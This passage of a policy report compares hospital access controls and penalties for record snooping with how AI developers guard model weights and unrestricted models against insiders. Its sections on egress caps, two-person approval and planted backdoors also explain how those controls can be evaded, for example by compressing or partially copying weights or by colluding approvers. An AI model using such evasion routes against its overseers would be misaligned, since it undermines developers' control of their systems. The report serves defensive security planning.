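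The standard list in DIPS already covered four of the six reasons Rostad had recommended, and the staff on Hystad's panel still wanted more. A better list makes the log easier to interpret, but it doesn't reduce the number of overrides. To do that, the hospital has to change its access rules so that a task no longer needs one. For example, it could give an employee doing a quality review access to the records in that review until the review ends. If the reasons in the Sørlandet log were accurate, this change alone could have removed up to 30 percent of the overrides.

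Rostad's thesis similarly concludes that access should follow the process of care. This is hard because somebody has to record the process accurately and promptly. A system that grants access based on care decisions would still refuse a nurse whose patient arrived on the ward before anyone registered the move.

### Access that no job required

Some access is much easier to remove because nobody needs it. In 2023, Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State agreed to pay $240,000 after an investigation into 23 security guards in its emergency department. The guards had allegedly used their own logins to open the records of 419 patients. The Hospitalist (2023) reported that the records included addresses, insurance details and some notes about treatment.

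Paul Redding, who works for a company that sells compliance software, asked why the guards had access to health information, and whether this was "by design" or "by error". The published settlement doesn't include an answer. A guard may need to know which room a patient is in, or that a particular visitor isn't allowed in, but doesn't need treatment notes for either. The hospital could have prevented the alleged snooping, without delaying anyone's care, by showing guards only what they needed.

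The settlement required the hospital to analyse the risks to its patient data and draw up a plan to reduce them, and federal officials will monitor it for two years. The hospital did not admit guilt. The government made the employer pay for what its staff had allegedly done, which gives hospitals a reason to fix their permissions as well as punish individuals.

Norwegian regulators found excessive access at many hospitals. The health inspectorate and the data protection authority jointly inspected the Bergen hospital trust. In 2008 the inspectorate said it thought the problem arose because access was based more on staff's wish for information than on patients' wish for privacy. It said staff got wide access so that they wouldn't need overrides, and kept it after the patient's treatment had ended. It also thought that snoopers ran too little risk of being caught and punished.

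Between 2005 and 2009 the data protection authority found faults in access control at every hospital trust it inspected. It agreed with the inspectorate that hospitals should demand better software from suppliers and strike a better balance between access and privacy. Several trusts then began to tie access to care decisions, but Hystad found no follow-up study of whether this worked. In 2014 an adviser at the authority told Hystad that it suspected much remained to be done but had no data.

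Unneeded access also builds up when people change jobs. The administrators on Hystad's panel complained that managers didn't follow the procedures for ordering and ending access, and that the record system wasn't linked to the personnel system. An employee who moved to another department could therefore keep the permissions from the old job. The administrators also had trouble seeing quickly what a person could open, so they might not notice that someone had too much access.

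### Nottingham's new controls

After the snooping in the records of the Nottingham attack victims, the hospital trust found that front desk receptionists at the Queen's Medical Centre had the same access as ward receptionists. Shehmar told the inquiry that the trust then limited the front desk receptionists to seeing only where a patient was. This is an example of least privilege, which means giving each person only the access that the present task needs. Such a restriction might have kept the Yakima guards out.

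The trust has also asked the supplier of its main record system, Nervecentre, to add a restriction for sensitive records. A user with special permission marks a patient's record as restricted and gives a reason. Anyone who then tries to open it sees a warning and has to enter their password, and the software logs the access separately. The supplier was still testing this in May 2026, according to Shehmar.

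The restriction doesn't seem to keep anyone out, since staff who could open the record before can still do so by typing their own password. It is closer to Vanderbilt's pop-up warning. The separate log may be more valuable. If the trust restricts only a few dozen records, somebody can check every access to them, which nobody could do with the routine overrides in Norway. But a manager has to apply the restriction before curious staff open the record, which for the victims of the Nottingham attacks would have meant applying it on the day of the attacks.

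Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust promised a new system in October 2026, One News Page reported. This is probably the monitoring software the trust described in May, which is meant to identify suspicious behaviour and raise alerts. The trust's executives agreed the funding in January, so the software was apparently still not in use nine months later.

Imprivata's monitoring software will cover the trust's three most heavily used systems. The later audits of the victims' records covered nine, so a snooper could still use a system the software doesn't cover. The trust plans to see how many alerts the software raises before deciding how many people it needs to review them, and it expects a backlog at first. Judging by other English hospitals that had alerts but nobody to read them, the size of that team will probably matter more than the choice of software. The trust also considered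 monitoring "spikes", presumably sudden surges of interest in one record, but decided this wasn't workable. That is unfortunate, because a surge is likely after a notorious crime.

No evidence yet shows whether these controls reduce snooping. Fortnightly checks of the victims' records were still finding nothing new in May 2026, but the record restriction was in testing and the monitoring software had not arrived, so neither can explain that result. The change to the receptionists' permissions might have helped a little.

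SC Media reported in July 2026 that national guidance also urged hospitals to adopt technical limits such as least privilege and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. Multi-factor authentication makes it harder to use a colleague's login, but it doesn't stop a nurse from looking up a neighbour under her own.

### How a manager can spot limits that don't fit

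A manager can see that access limits are failing without catching a snooper, because most of the signs are in figures the software already collects or complaints staff already make.

| Sign | Norwegian example |
|---|---|
| Overrides make up a large share of all accesses | 17 percent at eight hospitals in central Norway |
| Few overrides are emergencies | 180 of 33,577 at Sørlandet |
| The same ordinary task keeps needing an override | Quality assurance made up 30 percent at Sørlandet |
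| Users pick a reason without thinking | A third of the heaviest users at Rikshospitalet |
| Staff delay work or find ways round the limit | Psychiatric staff sent notes separately |
| Overrides outnumber what reviewers can check | About 550 a day at Sørlandet |

The share of overrides is the easiest measure to track, but it can mislead, because a hospital can bring it close to zero by giving everyone access to everything. Sørlandet's decision to widen access after complaints will have removed some overrides without making any patient's record more private.

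A manager should also count how many employees can open a record without an override. One way is to pick twenty patients at random, list everyone who can open each record today, and count how many of them are involved in that patient's care or paperwork. If 3,000 people can open a record and only 40 have a reason to, the limits are far too loose, even if the log has few overrides. If only 30 of those 40 can open it and the other ten have to override the rules every day, the limits are too tight, and the manager can use the log to find which tasks the rules missed.

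## Deciding how much to rely on penalties and how much on access limits

The hospital evidence applies to some of an AI developer's decisions much better than to others, because patient records, model weights and unrestricted models differ in how many people need them and how urgently.

### How a developer differs from a hospital

| | Hospital records | Model weights | Unrestricted models |
|---|---|---|---|
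| People who need access | Often thousands | Perhaps 20 who need to make copies | Safety testers and some researchers |
| Urgency | Minutes can matter | Copying can usually wait for approval | Most tests can wait, but delays add up |
| Legitimate accesses | About 192,000 a day at Vanderbilt | Very few copies | Many, often worded like misuse |
| Gain to the offender | Usually curiosity, occasionally money | A model that cost a fortune to train | Help with a weapon or a cyberattack |
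| Offender's skill and backing | Ordinary user acting alone | Possibly an engineer with a state's help | Anyone from a curious employee to a spy |
| Can the harm be undone? | No, but one look affects one patient | No, and one copy is the whole loss | The developer can end access but can't take back answers |

RAND's benchmark for withstanding insiders allows no more than 20 people to copy the weights. The best reason to limit this access is that so few people need it. Wrongly refusing access also does much less harm at a developer than at a hospital, since a researcher who has to wait until Monday loses a few days, whereas a doctor may lose a patient. The Norwegian override figures are therefore a weak argument against restricting access to weights. They are a stronger argument against restricting the use of unrestricted models, because honest work with those models is frequent and varied,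 and any rule written in advance will miss some of it.

A short list of authorised people also strengthens deterrence, because reviewers can check everything those people do. After someone posted anthrax spores to American targets in 2001, the FBI asked for a list of every laboratory that held the bacterium. The list was probably incomplete, because only laboratories that had sent or received the bacterium since April 1997 had to register (Morse, 2015, *Pathogen Security*). An investigator who starts with 20 names and a full log is much more likely to find the thief, and knowing this helps deter those 20 people.

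The size of the gain and the possibility of a state's help weaken deterrence and, to a lesser extent, access limits. A skilled engineer may get past them, but only by finding a flaw in the permission system, whereas the threat of a penalty does not stop someone who has decided to ignore it.

Engineers don't seem to be much easier to deter than nurses. Facebook fired 52 employees in 2014 and 2015 for abusing their access to users' data, according to Fox Business' *Facebook reportedly fired 52 employees who were caught spying on users*, which draws on a book by two *New York Times* reporters. Most were men looking up women they were interested in, and one tracked a woman to her new hotel after an argument. Alex Stamos, then the company's security chief, warned that hundreds of others may have gone unnoticed. If 200 had, Facebook caught about one offender in five. The company had a "zero-tolerance"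 policy, but in 2018 it was investigating new allegations and had recently dismissed a security engineer, The Washington Times (2018) reported. As with the hospitals, nobody knows how many employees the policy deterred. But Facebook decided that firing people wasn't enough, and told reporters it was also reducing engineers' need to see some kinds of data.

### When a fence is better than a fine

*Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) sets out when a state should prevent an act and when it should punish it. If people who pollute a reservoir are hard to catch, a fence works better than a fine, and it may cost less than guards. For bad driving, fines are much cheaper than putting a police officer in every car. Punishment is also the better choice when the authority can't tell beforehand which acts will do harm.

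Access limits work well for model weights because the developer knows in advance that almost nobody should be copying them, and it can keep staff out without interrupting most of their work. The developer has to rely more on penalties for unrestricted models, since testers and misusers may ask the same questions and it often can't tell which requests to block. It can still limit who gets to use these models.

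### An illustrative model of expected loss

A simple model shows how much each strategy might reduce the danger to model weights. All its numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows how often insiders try to steal weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that at least two frontier AI companies have lost research secrets to theft and that many similar cases unknown to the public are likely, but it doesn't give a rate.

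Suppose that 500 people can copy the weights, and that each has a 0.1 percent chance of attempting a theft in a given year. The expected number of attempts is

500 × 0.001 = 0.5 a year,

or one every two years. If better deterrence halves each person's chance, this falls to 0.25. If the developer instead cuts access to 20 people, it falls to 0.02. Doing both brings it to 0.01.

The expected loss is the number of attempts times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a successful theft. The table assumes that half of all attempts succeed and that each successful theft does 1,000 units of damage.

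| Policy | Expected attempts a year | Chance of at least one attempt in five years | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.5 | 92% | 250 |
| Deterrence halves each person's chance | 0.25 | 71% | 125 |
| Access for 20 people only | 0.02 | 10% | 10 |
| Both | 0.01 | 5% | 5 |

Cutting access reduces the risk more than deterrence because the cut is so large. To match it, deterrence would have to lower each person's chance of misusing the model from 0.1 percent to 0.004 percent, a 96 percent reduction. Even halving that chance may be optimistic, since California's threat of decades in prison reduced arrests by about 20 percent, though among people very unlike AI engineers.

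In the model, limiting access saves 240 units a year, so the developer should do it unless the resulting delays and lost research outweigh that saving. Once access is limited, halving the chance of an attempt saves only another 5 units, which is enough to justify a clear policy but not an expensive programme.

If the true chance of an attempt is ten times lower, expected attempts and losses also fall tenfold. Limiting access still prevents far more loss than halving the chance of an attempt, but it now saves only 24 units, so the case for accepting much inconvenience is correspondingly weaker.

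### Spies and unofficial copies

In the model, the 20 people who keep access are no more dangerous than the 480 who lose it, but a spy would try to become one of the 20. *AI Security Priorities* describes people using stolen identities and AI-generated images to get IT jobs. An intelligence service could also recruit someone who already has access.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that a foreign state gets someone into a post with access and has them attempt a theft. Suppose too that neither the number of posts nor the threat of prison changes this chance. Spies then add an average of 0.1 attempts a year under every policy.

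Access limits can also fail because staff get around them. RAND notes that researchers at a company with weaker controls may copy weights to a separate server to work on them, leaving copies that nobody tracks. If a frustrated team does this after the cut to 20 people, and another 200 employees can read its copy, 220 people will have access.

| Expected attempts a year | No change | Deterrence | Access for 20 | Both |
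|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| With a recruited spy | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| With an unofficial copy | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

With the spy included, limiting access reduces attempts by a factor of 5 instead of 25, and the spy accounts for five-sixths of the remaining attempts. Cutting the group again, from 20 people to 10, would only lower the total from 0.12 to 0.11. The developer would gain much more by making each attempt more likely to fail. One way is two-person approval, where the system blocks a sensitive action until a second authorised person approves it. If that stopped nine in ten attempts, including the spy's, it would prevent nine-tenths of the remaining thefts.

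A small group is also easier to vet. RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for employees with access to weights, which means 40 screenings a year for a group of 20 and 1,000 for a group of 500.

The unofficial copy undoes most of the benefit of limiting access, and the damage is probably greater than the table shows. Nobody logs who opens that copy, so a thief has less reason to fear getting caught. If this doubles the chance of an attempt among the 200 people who can read it, the total rises to 0.42 a year, almost as high as the developer's starting figure. Managers would still believe that only 20 people had access. A slightly looser limit that researchers can tolerate may therefore protect the weights better than a very tight one, as the Norwegian hospitals' trouble with overrides also suggests.

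### Why the first offence matters so much

A clerk who reads a patient's record does permanent harm, since the clerk can't unlearn a diagnosis. But the harm from one look is limited, and a clerk who gets away with it may look again many times. If someone would commit *n* equally harmful offences, catching them after the first prevents a share of the harm equal to

(n − 1) / n.

In the trial of warning emails, employees who got no email averaged 2.45 improper accesses. Stopping each of them after the first access would have prevented 59 percent of the total. Someone who copies a complete set of model weights needs only one access, so stopping them after the first would prevent nothing.

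Bengio and colleagues point out that people who steal weights wouldn't face the reputational, legal and commercial constraints that encourage companies to deploy models safely. Catching the thief might prevent a second theft or lead investigators to the buyer. With luck, investigators would also recover the only copy, but it would be reckless to plan on that.

A strategy that works only after detection can therefore protect weights only if the prospect of being caught deters the insider, or if someone detects the copying before it finishes. A reviewer can interrupt a ten-day copy on the second day, but nobody is likely to respond in time to one that takes ten minutes. So the value of detection depends partly on access limits, including limits on how fast data can leave.

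The developer can also punish steps that come before any harm. Shavell gives the example of an act that brings the offender a benefit of 50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm. A penalty imposed only when harm follows must reach 500 to deter the act, but a penalty for the act itself needs to be only 50. A developer could discipline anyone who moves weights to an unapproved server, whether or not a copy leaves the company. A modest penalty might then be enough, and the developer could impose it while the weights were still inside the company.

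Detection after the first offence is more useful against misuse of an unrestricted model. Someone planning a biological weapon would probably need many answers over weeks or months, so a reviewer who notices the early questions could still stop the project. For a cyberattack, however, a single answer might be enough if it contains a working way into an important system. A developer can undo secret alterations to a model once it finds them, but it needs to find them before customers or the next model's training depend on the altered version.

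### The case for relying on penalties and trust

A developer might accept that stolen weights cannot be recovered and still prefer to rely mainly on penalties and trust. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, made a serious case for trusting people who work with dangerous pathogens in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009). Although the strictest measures would have been easy to recommend after the anthrax attacks, the board judged the risk from insiders "likely quite small based on history" and argued that a burdensome national screening programme could do more harm than the insiders.

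The board reasoned that talented young scientists have other options and would choose fields with fewer rules. Research might move to countries with weaker regulation. Heavy screening could also isolate the scientists who stayed, which might increase the risk from insiders. Many of the people the board consulted thought the best defence was a culture of responsibility, and it often heard that engaged leadership was the most effective protection.

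All of this could apply to AI. A leading researcher who is often kept waiting for permissions can soon join a competitor, whose security may be worse. Most employees would lose their salaries and reputations by stealing, and treating them as suspects may erode their goodwill toward the company. A lockout at the wrong moment could also delay a fix to a dangerous model.

There is some evidence on how much restricting access to pathogens hinders research. Morse, who co-chaired the committee behind the first American rules, gives the number of papers published per million dollars of research funding before and after Congress tightened the rules in 2001 and 2002.

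| Subject | Papers per $1 million before | Papers per $1 million after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | −82% |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | −57% |
| Unregulated bacterium, for comparison | 26 | 17 | −35% |

If the comparison bacterium accounts for everything else that changed, the rules reduced the number of papers per dollar by about 73 percent for anthrax and 34 percent for Ebola. Morse warns that the rules alone don't explain the rise in costs, and the rush of money into anthrax research after the attacks could also have lowered the number of papers per dollar. That number is also a crude measure of useful research. But losing even a third of its research output per dollar would be a serious setback for an AI developer in close competition.

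### What the case for trust gets right

NSABB's argument doesn't support leaving model weights open to hundreds of people. It mainly opposed a national programme that might include polygraphs, psychological evaluations and credit checks. It accepted the principle of the existing rules, which restricted the pathogens to registered laboratories and to people who had passed a government check, and it wanted that check strengthened. Its position was closer to limiting access and then trusting the people who have it than to relying on trust alone.

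History is also less reassuring than the board suggested. The anthrax letters infected 22 people and killed five, and *Infectious bacteria as biological warfare agents* describes them as a suspected insider crime. One such attack is compatible with a tiny risk per scientist, but a developer has to multiply the risk per person by the number of people and the size of the loss, as in the model above, and the loss could be enormous.

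Some of the board's reasons for doubting that strict security would work don't apply to model weights. People can find most of the regulated pathogens in nature and grow a large quantity from a tiny sample, so even perfect laboratory security leaves other sources. An unreleased model has no natural source, and RAND considers it unclear whether 1 percent of a model's weights would be of any real use to a thief.

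The objection about research speed is partly right. RAND acknowledges that much existing software for debugging models and studying their internal workings gives users full access to the weights, and so fails the benchmark. Tight limits would therefore slow some safety research. A developer that restricts access to the weights before replacing those tools gives its researchers a reason to make an unofficial copy.

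Companies also have to rely more on trust to protect research ideas. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a company can keep weights on a few secure servers, but the techniques for building better models exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Dividing staff into groups that know only part of the work reduces what any one person can reveal. At the highest levels of protection, the company might also have to restrict researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for ideas than for weights. Most developers will probably have to accept that departing engineers take some ideas with them, and rely on contracts and the threat of prosecution to protect the most valuable ones.

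The sources differ on vetting. *AI Security Priorities* considers ordinary background checks insufficient and suggests something like government security clearances for AI companies. NSABB found very little evidence that additional assessments could identify dangerous insiders. Both could be right, since ordinary checks may be too weak and stronger ones unproven. A developer should vet the few people with the most access, but passing shouldn't be a reason to loosen any other control.

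Goodwill also matters for detection, because staff who resent the security department may not report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that in almost 40 percent of cases where a court convicted an employee of taking data, people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest.

The sensible compromise is to apply strict controls to very few things. NSABB complained that pathogens of very different danger were subject to the same stringent controls, and it wanted the list shortened or divided by risk. Its later guidance was similarly cautious about two-person rules. Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility* describes them as potentially useful, but only after a local assessment of the risks and effects. For an AI developer, copying the newest weights is an obvious case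 for requiring a second person, but requiring one for every question to an internal model would be unreasonable.

### Matching the measure to the insider

When a single offence could be catastrophic, access limits should be the main measure, because they still work on someone who ignores the threat of punishment. Penalties and warnings can be the main measure where offences are minor and the offender is likely to heed them.

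Alterations need a different kind of limit, because the people who could make them often need write access to do their jobs. As *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* points out, an insider can plant a hidden trigger without the elaborate break-in an outsider would need. The developer can require a second person to approve changes to the training code, since it can't take that code away from the engineers who write it.

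| Harm | Kind of insider | Main measure | Supporting measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at restricted projects or testing an unrestricted model's limits | Curious employee | Prompt warning about the specific incident | Access only to current projects |
| Misusing an unrestricted model | Employee seeking help with an attack | Access for few people and a limited time | Quick review of suspicious questions |
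| Stealing weights | Departing engineer | No standing permission to copy weights | Credible threat of prosecution |
| Stealing weights | Employee acting from grievance or conviction | Two-person approval for every copy | Fair handling of complaints |
| Stealing weights | Recruited or coerced employee | Two-person approval and a limit on outgoing data | Vetting, and a confidential way to report pressure |
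| Secretly altering a model | Any employee with write access | Independent approval of changes | Saved earlier versions and a record of every change |
| Any of these | Executive | Limits that no executive can waive alone | Outside review that the executive doesn't control |

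## Limiting access to weights and unrestricted models

The order in which a developer limits access matters, because some limits do nothing until others are in place. For example, a cap on the data leaving one server is pointless if a researcher keeps another copy of the model on a laptop. The developer should first find every copy of the weights, then reduce the number of copies and the number of people who can reach them, and only then harden the machines that hold the remaining copies.

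### RAND's five security levels

Much of the vocabulary for this work comes from RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with security experts, government staff and employees of frontier AI companies. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures that affect insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Log of who opens the weights |
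| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers only, with searches for stray copies |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Few people with access, two-person approval, no permanent permissions |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware cap on outgoing data, approved software only, encryption during use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, supervised entry for everyone |

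RAND's security levels first cover insiders at SL3. RAND left them out of SL2, although it called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could therefore truthfully claim SL2 while having little protection against its own staff. Defending against an insider who works for a foreign intelligence service requires SL4 or SL5, and RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

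RAND offers the levels as benchmarks rather than a formal standard. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state attacker.

Lisa Thiergart estimated in a May 2025 talk, *Security*, that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), another estimate from outside the companies, puts them at roughly SL3. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants American developers to be able to reach SL5 within three years.

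### Finding and reducing the copies

A complete list of weight copies includes versions saved during training, copies that researchers experiment on, and copies used to answer questions from staff and customers. According to Thiergart, some weights were still on researchers' own computers and laptops in 2025. Delaney and colleagues also want developers to track access to retired models that are still highly capable.

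The list should also include altered versions of models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes several kinds, including helpful-only models, models with extra training in hacking or biology, and "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour. A small variant made for one safety experiment may never be tested for dangerous capabilities, so nobody would know if it needed stronger protection. The article suggests automatically screening every internal model first to decide which ones need a full evaluation.

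Listing every copy of the model weights is useful because each later step protects only the copies the developer knows about. Making the list takes researchers little time, but it does not prevent theft by itself. The list's main weakness is that it goes out of date as soon as someone makes another copy, so RAND asks developers either to search regularly for new copies or to block unauthorised copying altogether.

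The developer can then delete the copies that nobody needs and move the rest to a few central locations. At SL3, training, research and the public service can each have their own copy, but employees can't make another. The machines holding the weights don't run less secure software or share hardware with other organisations. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, have to approve any new copy the company needs, perhaps for a new data centre.

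Keeping model weights on a central system removes forgotten copies, such as one on a laptop that a departing engineer might take home. This is less convenient for researchers, who have to share the system and wait when it is busy or broken. If it is too slow, they have a reason to make unofficial copies again. The system's administrators also become more attractive targets for foreign intelligence services.

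### Separating the permissions

Most people who work with a model only need to ask it questions. Others need to fine-tune it, which means training it further, and a few need to study or copy the weights. A developer that gives all of them the same permissions exposes the weights to people who don't need them. Delaney and colleagues suggest counting each of these groups separately, and also counting everyone who can use versions with reduced safety filters.

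| Permission | What a misuser could do with it | RAND's SL3 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the normal model questions | Look for a way past its refusals | No number given |
| Ask an unrestricted model questions | Get dangerous answers directly | No number given |
| Fine-tune a model | Remove its refusals or plant a hidden trigger | "Trusted researchers" |
| Run any code on the weights, with limited output | Leak the weights slowly | 100 people |
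| Work freely with the weights on an isolated network | Try to smuggle out a storage device | 50 people |
| Copy the weights | Take the whole model | 20 people |

A researcher can fine-tune a model without reading its weights. In the arrangement RAND describes, the researcher sends data to the server, gets back the model's results, and sends a signal showing how those results should change. The server then works out the adjustments to the weights internally. Security staff have to check even simple tools for this kind of work, because someone can collect all the weights by repeatedly running a tool that returns one at a time.

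People who study a model's internal workings need more freedom. RAND suggests letting them run any code on a server that releases very little data. Alternatively, they could work without restrictions in a room where the computers have no outside connection and nobody can bring in or remove a storage device. Such a room suits unusual research but is expensive and hard to provide for many people.

Separate permissions can still overlap. Someone who can fine-tune the normal model may be able to train away its refusals, which would give them an unrestricted model they don't have permission to use. The developer should apply the rules for unrestricted models to any fine-tuned version until someone has tested it. An engineer who can edit the software that controls access may also be able to grant themselves every other permission, which is why RAND treats changes to that software as sensitive.

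### Counting people and ending standing access

The limits of 100, 50 and 20 people are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed sharply about them. Some told RAND that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to roughly the low tens. Others thought such a reduction was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND argues that better tools can reduce this conflict, because researchers who can do the same work without reading the weights lose little by giving up that permission.

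The count of people with access should include administrators, contractors, executives and anyone who can give themselves access. It is safer to take the list from the permission system than from managers, who tend to know who is supposed to have a permission rather than who has it. A regular count identifies people who changed jobs and kept their old access, as happened in Norwegian hospitals. It hardly disrupts researchers' work unless they lose a permission they still need. It can miss indirect access, such as a shared account or an administrator's power to reset a colleague's login.

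The next step is to replace standing access with permissions that expire. Suppose 20 people each need to copy weights on two days a year. If they have permission all year, there are 7,300 person-days on which someone could misuse that permission or steal a login that has it. If they have permission only on the days they need it, there are 40, a reduction of more than 99 percent.

Time limits on access do more against outsiders who steal an employee's login, and against old permissions that everyone has forgotten, than against a determined insider. An insider can ask for access on the day they plan to steal the model, although they then have to give a reason, and the system records the request.

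Time limits on access can interrupt researchers' work. If a training run fails overnight and the engineer's permission has expired, expensive computers may sit idle until somebody approves a new permission. A developer can reduce these interruptions by giving the on-call engineer temporary permission for the whole shift. Time limits stop working if staff always request the longest period available or the system renews permissions automatically.

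### Two-person approval

Someone with temporary permission can still misuse it, so the most sensitive actions should require a second person's approval. At SL3, several people must approve each new copy of the weights, and at least two must approve every change to security-related code. RAND stresses that nobody should be able to bypass this, for example by forcing a change through or editing the file directly.

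If each of 20 people has a 0.1 percent chance of attempting a theft in a given year, as in the earlier model, the expected number of attempts is 0.02 a year. Suppose that a theft now needs two willing people. There are 190 possible pairs, and the chance that both members of a given pair are willing is one in a million. The expected number of willing pairs is therefore

190 × 0.000001 = 0.00019 a year,

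or about a hundredth as many. This assumes that the two people decide independently, which is optimistic. Friends may share a grievance, and a state that has recruited one employee may use them to recruit another. The system can make collusion harder by choosing the approver at random, so that a thief can't simply ask a friend.

A thief also doesn't need a willing partner if the approver isn't paying attention. Anthropic's *The ways we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, an AI coding tool that used to ask permission before each action, approved about 93 percent of the requests. The more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each one. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but the fall in attention is more worrying. Those users were supervising software, but a manager who sees fifty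 nearly identical requests from colleagues may well do the same.

Anthropic responded partly by automating the approval of safer actions. A developer could likewise automate the approval of routine requests and reserve human approval for the rare, dangerous ones. An approver who sees ten requests a year to copy weights has time to phone the requester and check the reason. Changes to code are much more frequent, so careless approval is a bigger danger there. The security team could occasionally submit a fake request that should be refused and check whether anyone refuses it.

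Pressure from superiors is harder to deal with. An engineer whose manager asks for a quick approval may worry about a bad performance review, and a security officer may not want to delay the chief executive. The approver should therefore report to someone outside the requester's part of the company. Under RAND's SL4, the security team can also refuse requests from developers, product managers and leaders, and staff learn how to report suspected wrongdoing outside the company, for instance to the FBI, if a senior official is involved. Requiring an executive's approval adds protection only if the other approvals are still required, since the executive may be the insider.

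SL4 requires at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of a change to the software that controls access to weights. Without this delay, an attacker who controls two employees' computers could propose a change and approve it overnight, before other staff had a chance to notice. The delay also slows urgent repairs, so the company needs an emergency procedure that staff don't use for routine changes.

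Nuclear and intelligence organisations have long experience with insider threats, but there seem to be no public figures on how often a second person has stopped one. RAND recommends that people with direct access to weights undergo checks comparable to the US Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people who work with nuclear weapons. It also lists spies who held trusted positions, including Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside American intelligence for well over a decade, and Marcus Klingberg, who passed weapons research to the Soviet Union while deputy head of an Israeli research institute.

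These cases show that the second person could also be a spy, even if they are senior. They don't test two-person approval directly, because a spy who reports what they read at work doesn't need a colleague's permission. Someone copying terabytes of weights would need it, so approval may work better for weights than for ordinary secrets.

### Restricting the software near the weights

An approved user can still run a harmful program, deliberately or because someone has tampered with it. Under SL4, machines with access run only programs on an approved list, a control called allowlisting. Allowlisting blocks unapproved copying tools and much malicious software. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report described such a control, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

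Researchers may find allowlisting one of the most frustrating limits, because they often want to try new software at once. Popular machine-learning packages also depend on a lot of third-party code. RAND thinks these packages would probably fail a strict review, in which case the developer has to secure them or build its own, and either option takes a lot of work. Allowlisting fails when an approved program is flexible enough to do something nobody intended, or when an attacker tampers with an update to trusted software.

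### Capping outgoing data

If all these controls fail, a cap on outgoing data can still slow a thief down. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection of 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying it takes

8,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds,

or about 2.2 hours. An egress limit of 10 gigabytes a day stretches this to 100 days. The developer then has more than three months to notice the theft, and the model has lost some of its value by the time the thief has all of it.

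A thief can shorten the transfer by taking a compressed version or only part of the model. Rounding each weight to four bits, or half a byte, halves the file, and RAND notes that such models still perform decently. Many large models consist of several specialised parts, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 gigabytes a day | At 50 gigabytes a year |
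|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 100 days | 20 years |
| Four-bit version | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 50 days | 10 years |
| A quarter of the four-bit version | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 12.5 days | 2.5 years |

The last column uses RAND's example of an SL4 limit, 5 percent of the model's size per year. The 10-gigabyte limit allows about 70 times as much data out. To keep a 100-day delay for the smallest version in the table, the developer would have to lower that limit to 1.25 gigabytes a day. RAND advises assuming that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the stored file's size.

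The cap has to apply to everyone's combined output. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. One researcher would need more than ten years to steal even the 125-gigabyte version, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in two and a half months. One researcher using the full quota would also output 12 gigabytes a year, which is more than the total limit RAND gives as an example for such work, 1 percent of the model's size.

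Some experts told RAND that caps on outgoing data are extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others said they are ineffective and severely harm it. They may have disagreed partly because they had different machines in mind. A research server can often stay under a cap by returning short results. But a cap of 50 gigabytes a year allows only about 137 megabytes a day, or roughly 34 million tokens of text. If each customer receives 1,000 tokens a day, that is enough for 34,000 customers, far too few for a popular chatbot. A public service needs another kind of protection, such as an interface that accepts questions and returns only text.

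A cap works even if the thief disguises the data, because it limits the number of bytes regardless of what they contain. It fails if the thief finds a route that it doesn't cover, such as a backup system or a disk carried out of the building. Someone with authority may also lift it for a legitimate transfer and forget to restore it. SL4 therefore calls for limits built into the hardware, such as low-capacity cables. Anthropic's limits worked at the network level when it described them in February 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, so they didn't fully meet that requirement.

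No practical data cap prevents misuse through ordinary questions. Instructions for a cyberattack might take a few kilobytes, and 10 gigabytes is enough for millions of pages of text. Thiergart points out that a valuable research secret may also be only a couple of lines of code.

### Encrypting weights in use

Developers can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. The machine's administrator may then be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware that the administrator can't inspect.

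RAND sets several conditions for confidential computing to protect weights. The protected hardware has to create the encryption key and never release it. It should run only code that reviewers have checked in advance, and that code should output nothing except the model's answers. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, but in 2024 the versions for AI chips weren't ready for large-scale use and didn't protect against physical attacks.

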